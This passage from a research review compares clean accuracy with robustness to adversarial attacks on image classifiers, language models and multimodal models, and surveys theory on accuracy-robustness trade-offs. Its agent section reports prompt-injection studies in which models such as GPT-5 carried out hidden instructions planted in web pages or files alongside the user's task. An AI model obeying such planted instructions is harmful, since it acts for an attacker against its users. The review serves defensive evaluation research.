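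Comparisons of undefended models in specialised fields need the same attention to the choice of attack as comparisons on the standard benchmarks. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) attacked AlexNet, VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0 on German traffic signs. The models lost only a little accuracy under FGSM at ε = 0.03, but each lost more than 40% of its accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.05. Training can matter as much as the type of image. In *Exploring Adversarial Watermarking in Transformer-Based Models* (2025), a vision transformer for skin diseases lost much of its accuracy under PGD after standard training but became highly robust after adversarial training.

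## Patches, altered text and multimodal models

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks on image classifiers make small changes across the whole image. An attacker might instead stick a printed patch on an object, reword a question or hide an instruction in a document. These attacks have no common perturbation budget, so studies usually compare accuracy before and after a fixed set of changes. The results depend heavily on whether the researchers searched for the most damaging changes.

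### Random and optimised patches

An adversarial patch is a block of pixels of any colour that an attacker pastes onto a picture. For *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) made ten square patches, each covering 5% of a standard 224-pixel picture and designed to make a classifier name a particular object, such as a banana or a sock. They optimised the patches against AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet together, then pasted them onto 5,000 ImageNet pictures and tested 127 models.

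Models' accuracy on images with randomly generated patches was close to a linear function of their clean accuracy. The correlation was lower with the optimised patches. Pintor and colleagues attribute this partly to adversarially trained models, which did better than expected from their clean accuracy.

Random changes and adversarial search measure different things. Let c(i, v) be 1 if a model labels picture i correctly after change v, and 0 otherwise:

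- accuracy under random changes = average over i of [average over v of c(i, v)]
- accuracy under a full search = average over i of [minimum over v of c(i, v)]

Suppose model A fails on 10% of pictures however they are changed and never fails on the rest. It scores 90% under both random changes and attack. Model B fails on a random 5% of changes to every picture, so it scores 95% under random changes, higher than A. An attacker who can try three changes per picture lowers B's score to 86%, below A's, and one who can try 100 lowers it to 0.6%.

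The ImageNet-Patch attack falls between these extremes because its patches were not tailored to each picture or, for most models, to the network under test. Pintor and colleagues list results for 15 models, eight of which are in the table.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with patch | Surviving share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model with extra training data | 83.8% | 77.4% | 92% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 73% |
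| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 67% |
| ResNet-18 (used to make the patches) | 69.7% | 28.9% | 41% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained by Salman and colleagues | 64.1% | 48.6% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained by another group | 62.5% | 49.5% | 79% |
| Network trained for shift invariance | 56.6% | 19.1% | 34% |
| AlexNet (used to make the patches) | 56.2% | 11.3% | 20% |

GoogLeNet and ResNet-18 have the same clean accuracy, but ResNet-18 is 18 points less accurate with the patches. The most likely reason is that the search targeted ResNet-18 directly, though the two models also differ in architecture.

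Among the 12 listed models that were not used to make the patches, clean accuracy and accuracy with the patches have a rank correlation of about 0.88. The correlation between clean accuracy and the share of correct answers a model keeps when the patches are added is 0.57. It rises to 0.90 without the three adversarially trained models, so the more accurate of the remaining models also tended to lose a smaller share of their correct answers.

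That advantage may not hold against patches made for the tested model. The three source networks are old and relatively inaccurate, and a patch should transfer best to similar networks. The shift-invariant network, which performs worst of the 12, has almost the same clean accuracy as AlexNet and may well be a version of it. Pintor and colleagues describe the benchmark as a quick first check, less accurate than attacking each model directly.

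### Reworded and misspelled questions

Most tests of altered text resemble the random patches, because researchers apply the same changes for every model and do not search for the most damaging change. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 language models on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), SQuAD (finding answers in Wikipedia passages) and AMEGA (open questions about clinical cases). A compressed version of one of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B, rewrote the questions, once with synonyms and once with a different sentence structure.

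| Benchmark | Kendall's τ, original and synonyms | Kendall's τ, original and new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points but hardly changed the order of the models. Twenty of the models had original accuracies between 57% and 86%, and each kept between 85% and 90% of its score. When models keep such similar shares of their original accuracy, their ranking almost has to stay the same, as it did among the adversarially trained NAS-Bench-201 networks.

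Kostić and colleagues also report that larger models lost more points on MMLU (r = 0.84 between size and loss) and conclude that size can make models more fragile, but larger models had more correct answers to lose. GPT-OSS-120b lost 9.7 points from 86.1%, or 11% of its score, and Llama-3.2-3B lost 7.0 points from 58.0%, or 12%. The three smallest losses came from tiny models that started below 40%.

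Some of the synonyms also made the questions worse, which may explain part of the lost accuracy. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the standard term.

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) found less stable rankings. They changed benchmark questions with typos, extra spaces, added punctuation and paraphrases, and ranked six open-weight models before and after each change. The order changed in 63% of cases, but that figure alone makes the rankings look less stable than they were, because a single swap between neighbours counts as a change and leaves ρ at 0.94. Without worked examples in the prompt, ρ averaged 0.87 to 0.91 when the researchers split words or added spaces around punctuation, but only 0.63 to 0.67 when they put quotation marks or blank lines around the question.

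Padding of this kind leaves every word of the question readable. The worst type lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by an average of 21.6 points across six benchmarks but Qwen-32B's by only 5.4, so the models seem to differ in sensitivity to format as well as in ability to understand the question. Models with high accuracy also lost points to misspellings and similar word-level changes. The worst of these changes lowered scores by 9.3 points for GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, 7.5 for Qwen-32B and 6.5 for Claude Opus 4.5.

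Heavier noise eventually produces a floor effect. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025), Qwen3-30B's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 94.1% to 48.2% at the lowest typo strength listed and to 1.1% at the highest.

### Misleading words in photographs

A typographic attack puts a misleading word in the scene, such as a note reading "taxi" beside a clock. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) collected 1,162 such photographs with handwritten sticky notes and made clean copies by covering the writing. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word. The writing lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 vision-language encoders, which match pictures to text.

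Clean accuracy is almost no help in predicting accuracy under attack here, because nearly every model scores close to 100% on clean images. The main results cover 22 models, including larger systems that answer in text. They score between 97.2% and 99.6% on the clean copies but between 33.9% and 96.8% on the attacked photographs. Two copies of the encoder ViT-L-14, trained on different data, differ by four clean pictures (99.5% and 99.1%) but score 74.7% and 40.1% under attack. GPT-4o has the same clean accuracy as the better copy and scores 96.8% under attack.

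A stronger language model may help a system tell an object from a label beside it. Three LLaVA systems use the same image encoder, which scores only 33.9% by itself under attack. The versions with 7 and 13 billion parameters score about 58%, and the one with 34 billion scores 84.9%. But Llama 3.2 Vision has 90 billion parameters and scores 71.0%, so size does not reliably predict robustness. Better reading could also make a model more vulnerable, because a label's meaning can mislead only a system that can read it.

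### Questions about physical scenes

Lou, Zheng and Zhao (2026), in *REDPHYS*, tested 13 multimodal models on 832 questions about physical scenes, such as what a car will do next or whether a robot has finished its task. They used 12 attack methods, including pixel changes, generated pictures and misleading instructions, and prepared every input in advance without access to the tested model.

Lou and colleagues report that more accurate models generally have a lower average attack success rate (ASR). They give no coefficient, but their published rates yield ρ = −0.77. Their ASR counts every wrong answer, including those the model gives without any attack, so a more accurate model starts with a lower ASR. The weakest attack method has an average ASR of 33.0%, while the error rate with no attack is 32.9%.

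The table removes this head start by dividing average accuracy under attack by clean accuracy. It shows seven of the 13 models.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Wrong answers, average of 12 methods | Surviving share | Wrong answers, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 72.8% | 45.4% | 75% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 71.7% | 46.9% | 74% | 64.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 68.5% | 45.2% | 80% | 61.9% |
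| Seed-2.0-Mini | 67.2% | 46.1% | 80% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.9% | 47.4% | 79% | 64.0% |
| Cosmos-Reason2-8B | 63.2% | 49.2% | 80% | 76.8% |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 59.6% | 52.6% | 79% | 74.8% |

Across all 13 models, clean accuracy and surviving share have a rank correlation of −0.66, so the apparent advantage of accurate models reverses. This is weak evidence that accurate models are more fragile, because some wrong answers to multiple-choice questions become right by chance under attack, and less accurate models start with more wrong answers. If a tenth of wrong answers became right this way, Cosmos-Reason1-7B's surviving share would rise by three points relative to Qwen3.5-122B's, which is most of the gap between them.

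In the prompt-injection test, the attacker adds a false instruction to the question and leaves the picture unchanged. This was the most effective method on 12 of the 13 models. Seed-2.0-Mini and Qwen3-VL-32B have almost the same clean accuracy, but their error rates under prompt injection differ by 11 points. Within the Qwen3.5 family, increasing model size from 9 to 122 billion parameters raised clean accuracy from 68.9% to 72.8% but did not lower the error rate under injection. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, its error rate under injection on a subset of 400 questions rose from 54.6% to about 67%, while its error rates under pixel attacks barely changed.

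Misleading text shown as an additional picture also worked against accurate models. It raised Qwen3.5-122B's error rate from 27.2% to 49.3%.

Median ASR was highest for robot manipulation and driving and lowest for general questions about scenes. Because ASR includes ordinary errors, harder questions could explain part of this difference. A smaller test on Gemini-3-Flash gives clearer evidence that the domain matters. Two pixel-level attacks lowered the model's accuracy on biomedical questions from 73% to between 58% and 61%, but had little effect on its accuracy on intuitive physics questions.

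### General ability and adaptive attackers

A model that can recognise a partly hidden object or understand a misspelled word will do better on both clean and altered inputs. General ability can therefore produce much of the positive correlation between clean accuracy and robustness to random patches and synonym changes. This robustness is useful to someone whose users make typos or whose camera has a dirty lens.

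An adaptive attacker keeps looking until a change works, so a model that rarely fails is still poorly protected if its failures are easy to find. In a crude search, Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of changes to MMLU questions for Qwen3-8B. The worst pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%, far more than either change alone. They did not repeat the search on other models, so its effect on the ranking of models is unknown.

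Tests on agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools, more closely resemble a contest with a real attacker. The attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or file. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition to attack 13 models. Scores on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, correlated with attack success rate (ASR) at only −0.31 (p = 0.3). ASR ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were more robust within the Claude family, but overall, model family and training mattered more than capability.

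*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used prepared instructions instead of live attackers and found a similarly weak relation. ASR correlated at −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Completion rates on the agents' own tasks did not predict ASR any better. GPT-5.4, GPT-5 and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite each completed 92.5% of the 40 tasks without an attack, but their ASRs were 12.6%, 26.3% and 41.9%.

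Greater ability can even make an attack more likely to succeed. GPT-5 often treated the hidden instructions as part of its assignment and carried them out alongside the user's task, which it still completed in 94.3% of attacked runs. According to a language model used as a judge, the hidden instructions influenced Llama-3.2-3B in 29.9% of runs, slightly more often than they influenced GPT-5. But automatic checks detected the attacker's intended result in only 16.2% of Llama's runs, compared with 25.8% of GPT-5's, which suggests that the weaker model often tried to follow the instructions and failed.

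Robustness can also change while the underlying model stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues added explicit warnings against hidden instructions to the prompts of five models and tested them on tasks where attacks had worked especially well. The average attack success rate fell from 58.2% to 14.3%. The warnings raised GPT-4o-mini's task completion by 8.6 points and lowered Gemma-3-12B's by 16.9, so they had no consistent effect on ordinary performance.

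## Theory and experiments on why accurate models can be fragile

Theorists have constructed some classification problems in which a very accurate model has to be fragile, and others in which a model can only become more robust by making fewer errors. These results do not conflict, because they concern different data. The proofs establish limits on what any classifier could achieve, whereas a ranking compares the particular models that training produces.

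### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made the best-known case for a negative relation. In their artificial problem, each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and two kinds of feature:

- one reliable feature, which equals y with probability p and −y otherwise
- d weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1

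Because η is small, a single weak feature barely predicts the label. But the average of all d weak features has a standard deviation of 1/√d, so its sign matches the label with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With η = 3/√d, this probability is 99.87%. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate if p = 0.95.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which moves each mean from ηy to −ηy. The weak features then have the same distribution as those of the other class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. With 3,072 weak features, the number of pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image, η is 0.054 and ε is 0.108, about a tenth of a weak feature's standard deviation. This budget is far too small to change the sign of the reliable feature.

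The attack also limits every other classifier. Let a be a classifier's error rate when the reliable feature agrees with the label, and b its error rate when they disagree:

clean error = p·a + (1 − p)·b

Take an example whose reliable feature is correct. After the attack, its weak features point to the wrong class, so it looks just like an unmodified example of the other class whose reliable feature is wrong. The classifier gets the attacked example right only when it would get that unmodified one wrong, which happens at rate b. By the same argument, its accuracy under attack is a when the reliable feature is wrong. A cleverer attacker might do more damage, so

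robust accuracy ≤ p·b + (1 − p)·a

Suppose the clean error may be at most δ. The classifier keeps the most robust accuracy by making all its errors where the reliable feature is wrong, since those cases are rare. Setting a = 0 and b = δ/(1 − p) gives

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.95, robust accuracy is at most 19δ. This limits a classifier with 96% clean accuracy to 76% robust accuracy, one with 99% to 19%, and one with 99.9% to 1.9%.

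The result requires an ℓ∞ budget of at least 2η, because a smaller budget cannot fully reverse the weak features, and the proof then gives no limit. It also requires p to be below 1, since a perfect reliable feature would allow perfect accuracy under attack. More training data would not help, because the limit comes from the distribution.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that, in this setting, a linear support vector machine trained in the usual way has more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, provided η is at least 4/√d and p is at most 0.975. With adversarial training, the classifier ignores the weak features, and its clean and robust accuracy both become p.

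Their experiments on real pictures show a similar cost, but not at every budget:

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Clean, standard training | Clean, adversarial training | Under attack, standard | Under attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.36% | 29.45% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 97.37% | 0.00% | 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 89.64% | 0.99% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 79.57% | 0.00% | 41.93% |

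On MNIST, making a model robust to perturbations of up to 0.1 does not lower its clean accuracy. With few training images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, robust models do have lower clean accuracy, as on the leaderboards. This drop is consistent with the theory, but also with other explanations.

### Errors in random noise

The case for a positive relation begins with random noise. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, consider a picture near a flat decision boundary and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise at right angles to the boundary can carry the picture across, and that part is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. If the boundary is at ℓ2 distance D, the error rate in noise is μ = Φ(−D/σ), and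 therefore

D = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

An error rate of 1% puts the nearest error 2.33σ away, and a rate of 0.01% puts it 3.72σ away. Making errors a hundred times rarer moves the nearest error only 60% further away.

If a model has a 1% error rate under random noise with σ = 0.1, there is an error at distance 0.23 from the original image. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, which is 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. An attacker can therefore cause an error with a change of 0.23, while random noise 24 times as long causes one only 1% of the time.

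Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula roughly held for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It was least accurate for an adversarially trained network, whose errors were further away than predicted. The formula can also be badly wrong for a single image. For a photograph of a panda, it predicted a "miniature poodle" error at distance 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. But an untargeted attack found a different wrong label at only 0.024.

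The formula uses the error rate in noise, which clean accuracy does not measure. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noisy images, it labelled 77.5% of test images correctly at σ = 0.15, while an ordinary network labels 95% of clean images correctly. They therefore see no conflict between their result and the finding that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy.

The averaging classifier of Tsipras and colleagues fits the formula exactly. Its error rate is 0.13%, and its boundary lies three standard deviations from the centre of each class, the maximum for that error rate. It is fragile because the limit on the attacker's changes applies to each feature separately. Changing each of the 3,072 features by 0.108 moves the input an ℓ2 distance of 6, twice the distance to the boundary.

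### Why the geometric limit does not rank models

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends the formula to boundaries of any shape. Among all sets of errors that occur with probability μ in the noise, the set beyond a flat boundary is the furthest from a typical noisy picture. So if a model's noise error rate μ is below one half, at least half of the noisy pictures are within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error.

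*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar limit that depends directly on clean accuracy. The artificial data are points on two concentric spheres in n dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the model has to identify which sphere each point is on. For any model, the mean distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(accuracy)/√n. With n = 500, this limit is 0.10 at 99% accuracy and 0.17 at 99.99%.

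One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points. An attack that stayed on the sphere still found errors at a mean distance of 0.18, although the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data, all came close to the limit, so on this dataset a more accurate network is also more robust.

Real images are not spread so evenly through their space, so the limit is looser. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors by placing a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contains 1% of the digits, and the mean ℓ2 distance to it is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the mean distance to an error was only 1.3. Robustness could therefore rise about fivefold before accuracy had to improve.

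They also placed a boundary across a direction in which the digits hardly vary. The set beyond this boundary contains only 0.01% of the digits, but the mean distance from a digit to the set is 0.084. A classifier that got this set wrong would have 99.99% clean accuracy, compared with 99% for one that got the first set wrong, but an attacker could fool it with changes about 78 times smaller. Both classifiers fall within any valid limit, and the one with higher clean accuracy is less robust.

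*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still leaves open whether real data have enough structure to escape the limit. Clean and adversarial errors can also occur in different parts of the input space. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) used an artificial visual task with a known true boundary and almost unlimited training data. Test errors tended to lie close to that boundary, where people also find the pictures hard, but adversarial errors turned up almost everywhere. Restricting the attacker to pictures that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors.

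### Classes far enough apart

If pictures of different classes were almost identical, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how far apart the classes are in four datasets. Perfect robust accuracy at budget ε is possible if every picture is more than 2ε from every picture of a different class. The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distances between pictures with different labels.

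| Dataset | Budget ε | Required distance, 2ε | Between training pictures | Between test and training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broad ones such as dog and bird. The figures for Restricted ImageNet and SVHN leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images.

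If all classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that chooses the class whose nearest member is closest to the input is both accurate and robust to changes smaller than r. A picture starts at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. If an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off in image classification comes from current training methods and is not intrinsic. They add that the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues uses normal distributions, which overlap however far apart their means are.

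This conclusion depends on treating a finite sample as if it showed the whole distribution, a limitation that Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The classification problem from Tsipras and colleagues shows how much the two can differ. Suppose a sample from it has 50,000 examples, each with 3,072 weak features. Two examples of opposite classes differ in each weak feature by random noise with a standard deviation of 1.41, and their ℓ∞ distance is the largest of those differences. Even the closest of the 625 million opposite-class pairs would be about 3.8 apart, while the test requires only 0.22. The sample would pass easily, although no classifier for that distribution can be both 99% accurate and more than 19% robust.

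Wide separation between classes in a sample of pictures is therefore weak evidence that new pictures will be as well separated. It does rule out one explanation for fragility, which is that the benchmark pictures lie too close to pictures of other classes.

### Why training may not find a robust classifier

The classifier in Yang and colleagues' proof needs the distance from a new picture to every possible member of each class, but a training set contains only some of those members. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that limited training data can prevent robust learning even when perfect clean accuracy is achievable. For any training set size, there is a family of two-class problems that each have a perfectly robust classifier. A simple algorithm always finds a linear classifier with 100% clean accuracy on these problems, but every learning algorithm has an average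 robust accuracy below 51% across the family.

Standard training can even move a model away from a robust solution. Gilmer and colleagues started a simple network on the two-spheres problem with parameters that classified every point correctly. After 1,000 steps of ordinary training, adversarial examples had appeared. The average loss had fallen while the worst-case loss had risen, because the training objective rewards confidence on typical points and gives almost no weight to very rare ones.

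Adversarial training corrects the objective but can overfit, as it did in Ding and colleagues' wider network. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' network similarly reached about 93% accuracy under ten-step PGD on training images but 43.5% on test images, so it could represent a boundary that was robust around the images it had seen.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting. On SVHN, with TRADES at β = 3, clean accuracy rose from 91.9% to 94.1% and PGD accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. On CIFAR-10 at β = 6, clean accuracy barely changed and PGD accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%. Gains like these would be impossible if the networks were already at an unavoidable trade-off. Dropout helped ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 less, raising clean accuracy by 1.7 points but lowering PGD accuracy by 0.4.

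### Learning from patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether real pictures contain anything like the weak features in the artificial problem. They define a feature as a function f that assigns a number to each picture, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled +1 and −1:

- f is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive
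- f is robustly useful if the average stays positive when an attacker chooses the worst allowed δ for each picture, giving y·f(x + δ)

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. A model trained only for accuracy has no reason to avoid such features.

To test whether non-robust features exist (patterns that help predict the label but that small perturbations can change), Ilyas and colleagues built training sets that look mislabelled. They slightly altered a picture of, say, a dog so that a standard network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on only such pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. If adversarial perturbations were meaningless noise, the new network should do no better than guessing.

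| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered towards a random class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered towards a class fixed by the original one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the hardest test. Every dog in training gets the same wrong label, so a network that learned what a dog looks like would give ordinary test dogs that label too. A network can score well only by using the small perturbations. Its 43.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing, is strong evidence that the perturbations contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary pictures.

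Ilyas and colleagues also altered pictures to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. A network given only standard training on these pictures was fairly accurate and somewhat robust on ordinary test pictures. Fragility therefore depends on the data as well as the training method.

### The 2026 replication

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiments. Its networks scored 62.0% with random target classes, close to the original result, and 33.4% with fixed ones, ten points below the original. Both scores are far above chance.

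The robust dataset did less well. A network with standard training on it kept 42.2% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255, compared with 3.7% for an ordinary network. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) had questioned how useful non-robust features are, and according to Crawford and colleagues it took a similar gap as a sign that robust features alone do not make a model robust. Crawford and colleagues found instead that the network trained on the robust dataset had gone back to using non-robust features.

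Their main revision divides adversarial examples into two kinds. Some change patterns that predict labels. Others, which they call adversarial bugs, exploit flaws specific to one trained network. To tell them apart, they attacked one network and ran the result through four others that differed only in their random starting parameters. If the others' outputs changed by less than a tenth of the usual difference between clean pictures of the two classes, the example was probably a bug. Training on examples designed to fool only one network gave test accuracies of just 11.3% and 7.8%, which supports the distinction.

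The next table shows the share of successful attacks that were probably bugs, for a network trained normally and one trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM optimises for parameters whose loss stays low even when they are changed slightly.

| ℓ∞ budget | Standard: accuracy under attack | Standard: share of bugs | SAM: accuracy under attack | SAM: share of bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
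| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.2% |

SAM raised adversarial accuracy at a budget of 1/255 by nearly 13 points, but the ℓ2 change needed to alter the predictive patterns stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that change to 1.61. So a model can lose many of its blind spots without giving up any useful patterns. Earlier work had also found that SAM adds some robustness at small budgets without lowering clean accuracy. Adversarial training presumably lowers clean accuracy because the model gives up patterns that help it classify clean images.

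The division is a matter of degree, as Crawford and colleagues say. It also assumes that networks with different starting parameters learn the same patterns, so a useful pattern that only one of the five networks had learned would count as a bug.

### Superposition and continuity

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) proposes that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions for different features then cannot all be at right angles, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This does little harm when few features are active at once. But an attacker can slightly activate many features chosen to push the same target feature, and the small effects add up.

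The effect of superposition on adversarial vulnerability has been tested in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition, and vulnerability mostly rose with it. Adversarial training reduced superposition, which suggests that superposition and vulnerability affect each other. However, making features rarer also changes the data, so the vulnerability comparison is not perfectly controlled.

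The evidence from ResNet-18, a real network, is less direct because nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that try to describe a layer's activity with a few features at a time. The autoencoders described the more robust versions of ResNet-18 more accurately, as expected if those versions had less superposition. PGD examples also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage. Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, but concede that they can't say how much it contributes.

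Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2023), in *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers*, propose that continuity is the obstacle to making a network both robust and accurate. Networks compute continuous functions, and Barati and colleagues prove that on some domains a continuous function cannot represent a decision boundary even though continuous functions can represent every small piece of it. They suggest training different classifiers for different regions, but say their theorem does not show that such boundaries occur in real problems. Continuity also can't rule out a robust classifier when the classes are well separated, because the distances in Yang and colleagues' proof are continuous everywhere.

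### What the arguments predict about rankings

Tsipras and colleagues proved that the best possible robust accuracy falls as clean accuracy rises, but models below that limit can rank in any order on robustness. In the same artificial problem, a classifier that averages only a fifth of the weak features has 91.0% clean accuracy and at most 9.0% under attack. The classifier that uses the reliable feature is both more accurate and more robust, with 95% on each measure. Averaging all the weak features gives 99.87% clean accuracy and at most 0.13% under attack. Kendall's τ between clean and robust accuracy is −0.33 for the three classifiers and 1 without the last one.

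A reversed ranking is likely only among models close to the ceiling, such as versions of one method with different trade-off settings. Su and colleagues' frontier selects for such models by construction. Yang and colleagues trained three CIFAR-10 networks with robust self-training, increasing the weight on robustness each time. Clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 84.6% and 83.9%, while PGD accuracy rose from 39.6% to 40.9% and 41.8%. Across all ten of their CIFAR-10 training settings, ρ is only −0.22, and it is 0.07 without the standard-trained network.

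The isoperimetric limit predicts that more accurate models will be more robust when they are close to the limit, as on the two spheres. MNIST networks are far below the limit, so it doesn't predict how they will rank. The formula for errors in noise is more useful for ranking real models, since it predicts that models with higher accuracy in Gaussian noise will tolerate larger ℓ2 perturbations. Clean accuracy would help predict robustness only to the extent that it correlates with accuracy in noise.

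If Yang and colleagues are right that the trade-off is avoidable, one model could rank first in both clean accuracy and robustness, and methods that reduce overfitting should often improve both. Today's most accurate model still need not be the most robust, because standard training is not designed to find the robust classifier that they infer exists.

On the non-robust-features account, a model's robustness rank depends on where its extra accuracy comes from. A model that gains two points by using more fragile patterns should become easier to attack, while one that gains them by making better use of shape may become harder. Ilyas and colleagues found some support for this in a test of five architectures. Adversarial examples made on another network more often fooled the architectures that learned better from the relabelled pictures. At very small perturbation budgets, the blind spots that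 Crawford and colleagues describe could change the robustness ranking of models with equal clean accuracy, or even of two training runs of the same model.

Superposition suggests a trade-off between accuracy and robustness among networks of the same size, because packing in more features improves accuracy but increases interference. A larger network has more room for features and might improve on both. That would fit Salman and colleagues' finding that wide networks lose less clean accuracy under adversarial training, but Ding and colleagues found a wider network less robust on ordinary CIFAR-10. Nobody has measured superposition across a set of models ranked by accuracy.
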